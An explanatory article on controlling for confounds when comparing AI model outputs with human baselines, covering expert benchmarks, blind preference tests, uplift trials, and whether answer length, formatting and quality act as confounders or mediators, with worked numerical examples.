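# Controlling for confounds when comparing AI model outputs with human baselines

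## Three ways of comparing people with models

Claims about what artificial intelligence can do often rest on a comparison with people. For example, a language model may outscore doctors on an exam, a panel may prefer its report to a consultant's, or students who can use it may finish an assignment sooner than students who cannot. The two sides usually differ in more than what researchers want to measure. One side may have written more, or had more time or better reference material. Controlling for confounds means designing the study, or adjusting its results, so that nobody mistakes these other differences for the one of interest.

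Suppose a patient with diabetes asks why their glucose rises before breakfast. A specialist replies in 100 words and a model in 200. Other specialists read both replies without knowing who wrote which, and most prefer the model's. This may be because the model explained the rise better, because the readers took length as a sign of care, or because the specialist knew just as much but had less time to write.

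In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior UK diabetes clinicians and a conversational agent running on GPT-5.1 answered the same 144 questions. Clinicians who did not know each answer's source rated the agent's answers 4.37 out of 5 on average and the human answers 3.58. The agent wrote more, but length did not seem to explain the gap after the researchers adjusted for word count.

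Longer answers do not always do better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, the chatbot's median answer was 186 words and the physicians' was 77, yet the physicians did better. The extra words are not always padding, either. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 3 was ideal. The physicians averaged 2.4, somewhat short, and the model averaged 3.4, a little long. The extra length in the invented case could therefore be a distortion or part of what made the answer better, and the preference alone does not show which.

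### The three designs

In an expert-baseline benchmark, researchers fix a set of questions and a scoring method, give the questions to people and to the model, and compare the model's score with the people's score, which is the human baseline. The people and the model seldom work under the same conditions, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, calls on developers to report any differences between the tests the two were given.

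A blind preference test does without an answer key. Judges see outputs made for the same request, with nothing to say who or what made them, and choose. In *GDPval* (2025), which covers professional work, experts in the relevant occupation received the request and its reference files and ranked unlabelled deliverables. In *Timeline-Bench* (2026), professional video editors watched an AI agent's cut and a reference cut as "Version A" and "Version B", in random order. (Some researchers, like Guo and colleagues, have judges rate each output separately instead of choosing. The reasoning is much the same.)

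*Timeline-Bench* follows *GDPval* in using a win-or-tie rate, which is the share of judgments that favour the AI's work or neither side. If two equally skilled editors competed and judges saw no meaningful difference half the time, each would win a quarter of the comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 75%. A rate above 50% therefore does not by itself show that the AI's work is better than the human's.

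The uplift trial is different because both groups consist of people. Researchers randomly give some participants access to a model, set everyone the same task and compare the results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that, despite the name "uplift", AI access does not always improve performance. It can also leave performance unchanged or lower it.

| Design | Unit | Treatment | Outcome | Natural conclusion |
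|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-baseline benchmark | A question or task | Who answers it, an expert or the model | Score under a fixed marking scheme | The model is better than experts at this |
| Blind preference test | A request, with the outputs made for it | Who produced the output | A judge's choice | The model's work is better than a professional's |
| Uplift trial | A person | Access to the model | That person's result on the task | The model makes people better at this |

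None of these conclusions implies another. A model can beat experts on a benchmark and still not help novices at all, because they may not know what to ask it or may disbelieve its correct answers, while a model well below expert level can help novices a great deal. Every conclusion in the last column also leaves out the conditions under which the study produced its result.

### The vocabulary of cause and effect

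Statisticians who study causation have a small set of terms that fits all three designs.

A novice programmer fixes a bug in 50 minutes with a model's help and would have taken 70 minutes without it. These two times are the programmer's *potential outcomes*, the results that the same unit would have under each treatment, written as Y(1) with help and Y(0) without. The effect for this person is Y(1) − Y(0), a saving of 20 minutes. Nobody can observe both outcomes, since the bug is no longer new to someone who has just fixed it. Researchers have to estimate the missing outcome from other people, and they usually aim to estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population.

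The *estimand* is the quantity a study is meant to measure, and researchers should define it before they choose a method. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, specify it by a population, a treatment, an outcome and a summary measure. For the diabetes case, one estimand is the average difference in quality rating between the agent's answer and a senior clinician's answer to the same question, each writing as they normally would. Another is the same difference with both answers held to 150 words. These estimands can have different values, and both values can be correct.

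A *confounder* influences both which group a unit falls in and its outcome. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and experts and the model would each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. The model answers all 100 and scores 60%. The experts can choose which questions to attempt, and they answer 40 easy ones and 10 hard ones. They get 39 right, or 78%. The experts score 18 points higher, though they are no better than the model, because difficulty affected both which questions they answered and whether their answers were correct.

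A *mediator* lies on the path from the cause to the outcome. If a model tends to write long answers and judges reward long answers, then part of the model's effect on the judgments comes through length. A confounder precedes the treatment and distorts the comparison from outside that path. Holding difficulty constant in the benchmark example therefore removes an error, but if a preference test holds length constant, it removes part of the effect that someone may have wanted to measure.

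A *collider* is a common result of two other factors, and selecting on it can create a relationship that was not there. Suppose there are 100 model answers and 100 human answers, and half of each are accurate. All the model answers read well, but only half of the human answers do, and half of those are accurate. A website publishes any answer that is accurate or reads well. It therefore publishes all 100 model answers, 50 of them accurate, but rejects the 25 human answers that are both wrong and badly written, leaving 75, of which 50 are accurate. A researcher who collects answers from the website finds that people are right 67% of the time and the model 50%, although the two were equally accurate before selection. Publication is the collider here, and collecting more published answers would not remove this bias.

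*Randomisation* means letting chance decide who gets which treatment. Suppose that employees who took up a model write ten reports a week and their colleagues write seven. If the adopters would have written nine anyway, being keener or more experienced, the model accounts for one report of the three. In general the observed gap is the effect on those who received the treatment plus whatever gap would have existed without it:

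observed gap = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among the treated + (average Y(0) among the treated − average Y(0) among the untreated)

Random assignment makes the term in brackets zero on average, including for causes the researchers haven't thought of, but the groups in a single small study can still differ. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, simple randomization can usually produce roughly comparable groups when there are several hundred participants. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110.

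Randomising the presentation order in a preference test controls only for order effects. *Timeline-Bench* shows two cuts in random order, which cancels out any general preference for the first one shown. Differences in who made each cut and how long they had to make it can still affect the result.

*Blinding* means keeping a study's participants or assessors from knowing information that could sway the result. As *Blinding in Clinical Trials* explains, proper randomisation makes groups alike at the start but does not stop people from treating them, or reading their results, differently afterwards. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, participants rated answers to patients' questions as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who actually wrote them. If the judges in the opening case had known the sources, their preference would have reflected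 their views of both the text and its author. Uplift trials can blind only the people who mark the work, because participants know whether they have a chatbot.

### Scoring higher and causing the higher score

The claim "the model scored higher" describes one occasion, with particular experts and questions, and is true if the arithmetic is right. The claim "being a model caused the higher score" depends on what the score would have been with a different author and everything else unchanged, which nobody observed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that benchmarks typically support descriptive claims at most, and that presenting such findings as causal is a pervasive error.

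That may be a little too strict for studies in which both sides handle the same items. In the diabetes study, every question has a human answer and a model answer, so a lucky draw of easy questions cannot explain the gap. But the two sides also worked under different conditions. The agent had passages retrieved from clinical guidelines and a computed summary of each patient's glucose trace. Each clinician wrote 24 answers, and a person may well write less in the twentieth than in the first. The study shows that one whole setup earned higher ratings than the other, but it is much weaker evidence that the difference came from the underlying model rather than the retrieval system or the clinicians' patience.

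Another difficulty is that "being a model" is not a treatment anyone can apply, because no one can change a clinician into a machine and keep everything else the same. Bashir and colleagues discuss the same problem with socioeconomic position, which affects health but is not a single intervention. Their usual remedy is to describe the trial one would ideally run. For the diabetes case, there are at least two. A clinic could send patients' questions to the agent instead of to its staff, with each working as they do now. Or researchers could give both sides the same materials, time and word limit. The first trial is useful to a manager deciding whether to use the agent, and it counts the agent's longer replies as part of the effect. The second is closer to what people mean when they ask whether the model knows more than the doctor. The published gap of about 0.78 points is mostly relevant to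 the first, and only for written case descriptions.

An uplift trial can control for confounds better, because researchers decide who gets access to the model. The measured effect still depends on what the other group had. Novices with a chatbot may do much better than novices with no tools but no better than novices with a search engine, so a report that mentions only "the control group" leaves readers to guess which comparison was made.

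### What rests on these comparisons

The most visible use of these comparisons is to claim that a model is superhuman. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) makes this claim in its title. When *Science* published the work, a press release said the method had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, thought highly of the paper but objected to that sentence. The task was to list possible diagnoses as a blinded second opinion, and nobody in the study was managing a patient in real time. Loose claims of this kind are common enough that Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed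 115 human baselines to find where they fall short.

Governments and developers rely on the same evidence. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report safety evaluations publicly. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers guidance on benchmarks and uplift trials to companies with duties under the EU law. Developers have also set risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* observes that many of these thresholds refer to expert-level work without specifying whether the expert may use AI. A model could therefore cross a threshold under one reading but not the other.

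A flawed comparison can make a model look more or less capable than it is. A human baseline from tired or poorly motivated experts makes the model look more capable. Underestimating a model is more worrying for safety. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, companies could until recently point to models doing worse than experts on biology benchmarks to help rule out risks. The experts who picked the easy questions scored 18 points higher than a model that was their equal, which would have given false reassurance of this kind.

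An uplift trial would be a more direct test of whether a model helps someone do harm, but it is slow. METR notes that a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Developers launched four new frontier models in the time one such trial took. A company deciding on a release will therefore often have only benchmark scores and preference rates, neither of which comes from randomly assigning who does the work.

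## Whether length, style and quality are confounders

Researchers often adjust comparisons for length because they regard length as a confounder. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which corrects a chatbot leaderboard for answer length, calls length a confounder in some passages and an undesirable mediator in others. The label matters because adjusting for a mediator changes which effect the study measures and can introduce a new error.

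### Why length is usually a mediator

The argument runs as follows.

1. The author comes before the text. When a clinic sends a question to a specialist or a model, the answer does not yet have a length or a style.
2. The choice of author affects both. In the diabetes study by Guo and colleagues, for instance, the agent wrote more than the clinicians.
3. Judges respond to length and style, rightly or wrongly.
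4. Part of the author's effect on the judgment therefore runs through length and style, and holding them constant removes that part.

Length correlates with both the author and the verdict, but it is not a confounder as VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) define the term in *On the definition of a confounder*. Their definition requires a confounder to precede the exposure (the supposed cause) and belong to some minimal set of variables that together remove the confounding. They also allow a slightly wider version, which admits any variable that the exposure does not affect. An answer's length fails both versions because the author affects it. Many people recognise a confounder by its correlation with both exposure and outcome, but VanderWeele and Shpitser point out that statisticians traditionally applied this test only to variables that precede the exposure. Even there the test is unreliable,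 since controlling for some of those variables adds bias.

Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, describe the backdoor criterion, a common rule for choosing which variables to adjust for. The chosen variables must block every path that links the outcome to the causes of the treatment, and they must not include anything the treatment affects. A regression can adjust for length as easily as for question difficulty, but correlations alone do not show which of the two is a confounder. Researchers have to decide that from what they know about how the texts were produced.

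### The text as outcome and as treatment

Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, separate studies in which text is the outcome from studies in which it is the treatment. If researchers ask how an intervention changes what people write, the text is the outcome. If they show people different biographies of a candidate and ask for a rating, the text is the treatment. A blind preference test contains both, one after the other:

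author → text (length, style, content) → judgment

This double role explains some of the confusion over length. Suppose researchers want to know whether long answers sway judges. Length is now the treatment and the author is a confounder, because models write more and may also win approval for other reasons, such as accuracy. These researchers should adjust for the author. It does not follow that researchers who study the effect of the author should adjust for length. (Showing judges whole texts at random would not isolate the effect of length either, since long answers differ from short ones in other ways.)

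### Differences that do confound

One way to check whether a feature is a confounder is to ask whether it would have been different if someone else had answered the same request. Answer length probably would have been different, but question difficulty would not.

*Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) describes a case with both sorts of variable. A hospital introduces an AI tool that helps clinicians draft their notes. The type of visit, the clinician and the time pressure may affect both whether a clinician uses the tool and what the note looks like, so these are confounders. The tool may also make notes longer, more formal or more uniform. Someone who compares ratings of notes written with and without the tool should therefore adjust for the type of visit, but not for length without a further reason.

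Comparisons of human and model answers have the same kind of confounders. The questions may differ in difficulty, and the raters may differ too. Suppose a team collects and rates the human answers one year, then collects the model's answers the next year and hires a new panel to rate them. If the first panel approves 50% of whatever it reads and the second approves 70%, the model scores 20 percentage points higher for work of the same quality. The year determined both who wrote the answers and who judged them. Adjusting for the panel corrects the comparison, though it is better to have the same panel rate both sets.

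Whether length is a confounder depends on whether the request set it or the author chose it. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* makes a similar distinction. Socioeconomic position at birth may confound a comparison of health between racial groups, but a person's position in adulthood may partly result from how society has treated their race, which makes it a mediator. The length a request asks for resembles position at birth. If the specialists had a form with a 100-word limit and the model had no limit, the limit is a condition of the study and researchers should equalise it. When both have the same limit, the length each author chooses within it is part of what that author did.

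One good reason remains to adjust for a variable that the treatment affects, which is that it can stand in for an earlier variable that nobody recorded. Rosenbaum's (1984) *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* gives this as one of two circumstances in which the adjustment may be advisable when researchers have not assigned the treatment themselves. His example is second-year high school test scores, which can substitute for missing scores from before high school. Similarly, if someone has kept a set of answers but lost the requests, the length of each answer may be the best available clue to how demanding the request was.

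Rosenbaum's other circumstance is when the two groups differ greatly on something the treatment should hardly have changed. If most of the human answers were about children and most of the model's were about adults, a more natural explanation would be that the two sides had received different questions than that models prefer to write about adults. In both circumstances, Rosenbaum suggests that researchers vary their assumptions about how much the treatment changed the variable. If the requests behind the answers have been lost, researchers could assume that a model adds nothing, 50 words or 100 words to what a person would have written, and check whether the conclusion holds under each assumption.

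### When the gap is 18 points and when it is zero

Suppose models write long answers 80% of the time and people 20% of the time. Judges approve 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones, whoever wrote them. The approval rates are then:

model: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

people: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

The total effect of having the model write is 18 points. Among long answers alone there is no difference, and among short answers there is none either. If nothing else influences both length and approval, this zero is the controlled direct effect, which Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines as the average difference between two outcomes with the mediator fixed at the same value m:

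CDE(m) = average of Y(model, m) − Y(person, m)

Both numbers are correct. Pearl explains the choice between them with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. A health service needs the total effect if it wants to know how much the drug helps patients who use aspirin as they normally would. If it is deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment, it needs the drug's effect both with and without aspirin.

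A clinic that plans to send out the model's answers unchanged is in the first position, so the 18-point difference applies to it. If its messaging system cuts every answer off at 100 words, the clinic will not get that difference and needs to know the difference at that length. The difference of zero is also useful to a manager who would rather keep the specialists, because it implies that they could match the model's approval rate just by writing more, provided that the judges really were responding to length. It is also the better figure for someone who wants to know whether the model offers anything that a wordier person would not.

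The value of m should also be stated, because the adjusted difference can depend on it. Suppose judges approve only 30% of the model's short answers, perhaps because it drops important caveats when it has to be brief, and everything else stays the same. The total effect falls to 16 points. The model still ties with the human baseline at the long length, but trails by 10 points at the short length. Saying "Adjusted for length, the model is no better" would be accurate for long answers but too generous to the model for short ones.

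A third option is to estimate what Pearl calls the natural direct effect, which holds the mediator in each case at the value it would have had without the treatment. Here the model would write a long answer wherever the person had written one and a short answer everywhere else. If length does not depend on the question, the model would get 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38% approval, 8 points below people. In medicine this effect is hard to estimate, because no one can observe how much aspirin the same patient would take both with and without the drug. It is easier to estimate for written answers, because researchers can see how long the human answer to each question was and ask the model for one of that length.

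Some researchers call length a confounder because they want to measure quality but can observe only judges' approval, and they suspect that judges favor longer answers even when they are no better. If so, the 18 points measures approval accurately but quality poorly. This is a flaw in the judging, so it would remain even if researchers assigned every question to its author at random. Adjusting for length may be a reasonable correction, but only if length contributes nothing to quality, which researchers need to show.

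### When matching on length misleads

Adjusting for length worked in the first example because only length affected approval. In a second example, 20% of people are well informed about the question. They write long answers, and judges approve 80% of them. The other 80% of people know little and write short answers, and judges approve 40% of those. The model always writes long answers, and judges approve 65% of them.

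People average 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%, so the total effect is 17 points in the model's favour. A researcher who worries about length compares long answers only with long answers. All the long human answers come from the informed fifth, and the model trails them by 15 points. The researcher could mistakenly conclude that the model's lead was due to verbosity and that people are better.

But the controlled direct effect concerns what would happen if everyone wrote long answers, including the people who know little. If judges then approved 50% of that group's answers, people overall would average 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%, and the model would lead by 9 points.

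| Comparison | Model | People | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes as they normally would | 65% | 48% | 17 |
| Only answers that happened to be long | 65% | 80% | −15 |
| Everyone has to write long | 65% | 56% | 9 |

Matching on length went wrong because knowledge affects both how much people write and how well they do. Everyone in the matched human group is informed, compared with 20% of people in general. Among long answers, being informed adds 30 points, so the selection adds 0.8 × 30 = 24 points to the human side and turns the model's lead of 9 into a deficit of 15. The −15 is a valid comparison between the model and people who know enough to write at length, but it doesn't measure the effect of authorship at equal length.

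Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, call this kind of error post-treatment bias and give an example with the same structure. A school randomly assigns some students to a civics class to see whether it makes them more likely to vote. The researchers then compare only students who report low political interest afterwards. Those who took the class and whose interest was still low are probably the hardest to engage in politics, and disproportionately the poorest. Those who did not take it include many whose interest the class would have raised. The class can then seem to reduce voting even though it increased it. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, but selecting on interest made them different. Montgomery and colleagues show that this bias can go in either direction and be any size.

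The same thing has happened with real data. VanderWeele (2015), in *Mediation Analysis*, describes a randomised trial in which cognitive behavioural therapy reduced symptoms of depression and also led more patients to take antidepressants. One might add antidepressant use to the regression to find out how much of the benefit came from the drugs, but the result suggests that antidepressants make people more depressed. VanderWeele thinks the patients who took them were almost certainly in more difficult circumstances to begin with, since the trial randomised the therapy but not the drugs. Similarly, a study that randomly assigns questions to people and models does not randomise the length of their answers.

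Adjusting for length can introduce bias, so adjusted results in general call for caution, including the finding by Guo and colleagues that word count did not seem to explain their agent's lead. If tired clinicians write answers that are both shorter and worse, a comparison at equal length gives more weight to the answers clinicians wrote when they were fresh. The adjustment then makes clinicians look better than they would if all of them had to write at that length. In the study by Guo and colleagues, this bias would have worked against the agent, which still came out ahead, but in other studies it could hide or reverse a real difference.

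Measuring knowledge helps, but adding it to the regression as another control is not enough, because how much the author knows depends on whether the author is a person or the model. Holding knowledge constant would therefore remove part of the effect that researchers want to keep. VanderWeele recommends other methods for this situation, including marginal structural models, which reweight the data. For example, suppose 20 of 100 people are informed, and all 20 write long answers, as do 8 of the 80 uninformed people. These 28 long human answers win about 71% on average. Reweighting counts each of the 8 uninformed people's answers ten times, so that they represent all 80. This restores the proportions of 20 to 80 and lowers the average to the correct 56%.

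In the original example no uninformed person wrote a long answer, so there is nobody to reweight. The 50% could come only from an assumption or a new experiment. Pearl notes that researchers can estimate controlled direct effects from experiments that randomise both the treatment and the mediator. Here they would randomly assign an author and a length to each question, which gives four groups (person or model, short or long). Uninformed people would then have to write some long answers, so the data would include those results.

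Dropping texts can bias a comparison just as adjusting for length can. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which researchers used either a Latino or a non-Latino white name to email election officials a question about voting. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, but the name had already affected whether officials replied. Officials who answer everyone may be friendlier than those who answer selectively, and the two sets of replies may contain different proportions of each. A comparison of human and model answers would have the same problem if it discarded human answers under 50 words as careless, or left out the questions that the model refused.

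These mistakes are common even among people trained to avoid them. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and found that 35 controlled for a variable that the treatment could have affected, dropped cases based on one, or both. In 9 of the 75, the article's own analyses showed that the treatment had affected the variable. The simplest protection is to measure variables such as knowledge before participants start writing. But Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) warn in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that measuring something beforehand can change how participants react to the treatment. A quiz about glucose, for instance, may remind specialists of points that they then include in their answers.

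### Length that carries information

Researchers often can't change a text's length without changing something else, though the examples so far have assumed they can. In the preprint of the article on texts, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) imagine two biographies that mention a candidate's military service, one of which adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. The addition makes that biography a sentence longer, but a reader who thinks less of the candidate is reacting to the discharge rather than the length.

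A specialist who has to cut an answer from 200 words to 100 can remove repetition or remove the paragraph on when to call the clinic. The resulting answers would be the same length but differ in value, so the effect of limiting answers to 100 words is well defined only if researchers specify how the answers are shortened. The first worked example has the same problem. Judges approved 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones, perhaps because padding impressed them, or perhaps because the long answers contained more of what patients needed. If the long answers did contain more of what patients needed, the model's 18-point lead is a difference in helpfulness, and adjusting for length removes it.

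Approval rates cannot show whether raters favor longer answers for their length or their content. A researcher could ask experts to count the correct and relevant points in each answer and check whether the longer ones contain more. Dubois and colleagues also had to guard against developers who might deliberately truncate answers to questions their model handled badly, so that a correction for length would compensate for the failures.

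### Formatting that aids reading

Formatting is harder to classify because its value depends on the reader and the task. Numbered steps help a patient change the sensor on a glucose monitor without missing a step, so they are part of what makes those instructions good. The same numbering in a reply to a frightened patient may not help, or may seem cold. Researchers who hold formatting constant in both cases remove a real advantage from the instructions but may remove only decoration from the reply.

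It also matters where the formatting came from. If the specialists typed into a plain text box and the model's replies appeared with headings and bold type, the software produced at least part of the difference, because specialists with the model's interface might have used headings too. As with the form that had the 100-word limit, showing both answers as plain text removes an unfair advantage. If both sides had the same editor and only the model formatted its answers, plain text removes a real difference in how the model and the specialists wrote.

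Researchers who adjust for formatting by counting headings and bullet points are using a crude measure of how well a page is laid out. VanderWeele explains that, in simple models, random errors in measuring a mediator make the indirect effect look smaller than it is and the direct effect look larger. Some of the benefit of good layout would therefore remain after the adjustment, and a careless reader could credit it to the model's knowledge.

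### Quality as the target

Whether the higher quality of a model's answers is a confounder, as is sometimes claimed, depends on what the researchers want to know. If they want to know whether the model or humans do better work, quality is what they are measuring. Comparing only answers of equal quality would then guarantee a tie, apart from differences caused by the judges' tastes or mistakes.

To test whether judges favour or penalise machine writing, a comparison should hold quality equal. Pearl uses the legal test for discrimination in hiring to show when a direct effect is the right target. A court asks whether the employer would have decided differently if the applicant had been of another sex and everything else had been the same, not how sex affects qualifications or how qualifications affect hiring. Here, quality corresponds to qualifications, and the bias is the direct effect of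 authorship.

Researchers rarely have a measure of quality that does not come from judges. If the judges who score quality share the bias, an answer from the disfavoured side must be better to receive the same score. Matching on that score would then compare answers of unequal quality and could hide the bias.

An author's skill exists before the text does, so it can be a confounder. It would be one if, for example, a hospital's weaker specialists had passed their questions to the model while its stronger ones had answered their own. In most comparisons, though, the choice of participants determines the skill level of the human baseline. A study that recruits first-year students measures the difference between the model and first-year students. That comparison needs no adjustment for skill, but it cannot support a claim about experts.

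### Whether authorship can be a cause at all

All of this assumes that authorship has an effect that length can mediate. One could object that it doesn't, because nobody can turn a specialist into a model. Epidemiologists have had the same dispute about race. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* reports that many authors think race and ethnicity are not well-defined interventions, and it collects several replies.

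One approach is to change a single detail that evaluators see and leave the rest alone. Researchers can alter the race stated on a job application or in a fictitious patient's file, and the emails to election officials worked the same way. For texts, the equivalent is to show the same answer to some judges as a specialist's and to others as a model's. This is a clean experiment, but it measures the effect of the label. The officials' replies show how they treated a Latino name, not what Latino voters would have written. A blind preference test removes the label, so it has to compare different answers.

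That reply is to describe a trial that someone could run, like the two imagined for the diabetes case. Researchers can choose at random where each question goes, so both the total effect and the effect at a fixed length describe possible experiments. (Some epidemiologists are content to speak of causes that no one could manipulate. The argument about length doesn't depend on whether they are right.)

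Part of the objection still holds, because "a person" and "a model" are vague. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that an effect becomes unstable when one treatment name covers several versions that act differently. "A person" may be a senior specialist with half an hour or a junior one with five minutes. "A model" includes its instructions, and a developer can add a line asking for fewer than 100 words. Length then depends partly on which version the researchers chose to run, and a different line could have changed the total effect without any change to the underlying model. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by reporting the instructions and limits on both sides. A claim such as "models beat people by 18 points" doesn't specify which models, which people or how much each had been asked to write.

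## Who the human baseline is and the conditions it worked under

The result of a human baseline can change with the people tested and the conditions they worked under. To see how well researchers handle this, Wei and colleagues reviewed the literature on measurement and AI evaluation, drawing on fields such as psychology and economics that have long compared groups of people. They developed recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline, condensed them into a checklist, and applied it to the 115 baselines. They conclude in a plain-language summary that most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Many studies used too few people or, in effect, gave people and models different tasks.

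Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer should report how many people took part in its human baseline, what qualifications they had, how it recruited them and what resources they could use. A developer without a baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference such as expert judgment.

### Conditions that create or hide a gap

Suppose a specialist and a model each have a 40% chance of solving a problem on any one attempt. The specialist tries once, but the researchers run the model five times and count the problem as solved if any run succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the model solves 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of such problems, and its 52-point lead comes entirely from the extra attempts.

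Unequal time and tools can hide a gap between humans and a model as well as create one. If specialists have five minutes per answer and no reference books while the model can search clinical guidelines, they may only tie with it even though they know more. A reader would wrongly conclude that the two are equally knowledgeable.

Pay and workload affect effort. The same specialists could produce different baselines depending on whether they earn a flat fee per answer, which rewards speed, or a bonus for correct answers, which rewards care. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* (2022) points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring. People tire, and the clinicians in the diabetes study may have.

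The instructions given to the human baseline matter because people can't aim to meet criteria they don't know about. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 gave better feedback on maths questions than teachers did. The teachers didn't know the marking criteria when they wrote their feedback, which may have contributed to the gap.

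### Four meanings of "human level"

In their own study, Chen and colleagues took 90 answers from programming students who had to explain in plain English what a piece of code does. Nine teaching assistants each wrote feedback on 30 of the answers, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote feedback on all 90. Three of the researchers scored every message from 0 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. The model averaged 8.50. Whether that is above human level depends on which human figure one chooses:

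| Human baseline | Score | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine assistants | 7.91 | 0.59 |
| The middle assistant of the nine | 8.00 | 0.50 |
| The best assistant | 9.63 | −1.13 |

Chen and colleagues prefer the average as a benchmark, because it is closer to what most students receive. That seems right for a course with about 300 students, where the best assistant cannot answer everyone. It would be the wrong benchmark for a claim that the model gives better feedback than any person can. (The best assistant's score is probably a little flattering, since the highest of nine averages tends to belong to someone who was lucky as well as good. But this assistant was also a co-instructor with a particular interest in teaching.)

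Even the model's lead over the average assistant is uncertain, because the 270 human messages come from only nine people, whose averages vary widely. There are enough messages to make the difference statistically significant, but treating the nine as a sample of teaching assistants in general gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7.1 to 8.7 for the average assistant, which includes the model's 8.50. Collecting more messages from the same nine people would do little to narrow the interval.

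A fourth possible baseline is a pooled panel. Suppose three virologists answer ten questions. The first gets questions 1 to 6 right, the second 3 to 7 and the third 6 to 9, so they score 60%, 50% and 40%. A model that scores 70% beats each of them. But between them they got nine questions right, so a panel that could always recognise which member was right would score 90% and beat the model. A panel that got a question right only when at least two members did would score 50%. A description of a panel baseline is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the experts combined their answers.

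In the feedback study, the assistants and the model worked under similar but not identical conditions. The assistants had no time limit and, like the model, received guidelines covering all five marking criteria. But the researchers finalised the criteria after collecting the human feedback and before collecting the model's. They had told the assistants not to provide the correct solution directly, whereas they told the model not to reveal any part of it beyond what the student already understood, which is nearly the wording of the criterion for full marks. The researchers also chose o1 after trying three models on 15 of the student answers, but kept all nine assistants. Both differences favoured the model, though probably not by much.

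### Performance and competence

The lowest-scoring assistant typically wrote "Incorrect answer" followed by the solution. Chen and colleagues suggest that this person, who had long experience marking code as right or wrong, may have treated the exercise as grading. The score of 5.97 may therefore be a poor measure of how good this assistant's feedback could be after a short briefing.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits Firestone (2020) with applying the distinction between performance and competence to comparisons between people and machines. Performance is what someone does on a task, and competence is the underlying ability. Performance may be a poor guide to competence if researchers administer the task differently to people and machines. The two correspond to different estimands. A department deciding who should write feedback next term needs to know how its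 teaching assistants perform with the training they get. Someone who claims that a model understands teaching better than the assistants do is claiming something about competence, and needs to rule out the possibility that the assistants misunderstood the instructions.

Models can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. One such reason is a task demand, which is a challenge the test adds on top of that ability. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrow this idea from research on children, who may fail a reasoning test because they did not understand the question. In an arithmetic test, word problems add a demand for reading, while larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder.

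Hu and Frank tested the same abilities using more and less demanding tasks. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In the more demanding version, the model had to write out an answer. In the less demanding one, the researchers checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one. For grammar, the more demanding method was to ask the model which of two sentences was more correct, and the less demanding one was to compare the probabilities it gave to each sentence.

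Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate how far a weak model falls short of people. Easier formats also have problems. Hu and Frank note that multiple-choice scores depend on which wrong answers the test's designers include, and that another study found models did better at producing answers than at choosing among deliberately difficult options.

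Researchers disagree about whether to give people and models identical conditions or equivalent ones. Identical conditions make it harder for researchers to favour one side, even unintentionally. But the same conditions can impose different demands. A person may get practice questions and a chance to ask what the task means, while a model may receive only the written question. In other cases identical conditions are impossible. For example, researchers can't directly measure the probability a person assigns to a word, as they can with a model. Hu and Frank suggest that the nearest human equivalent may be how quickly someone reacts to the word.

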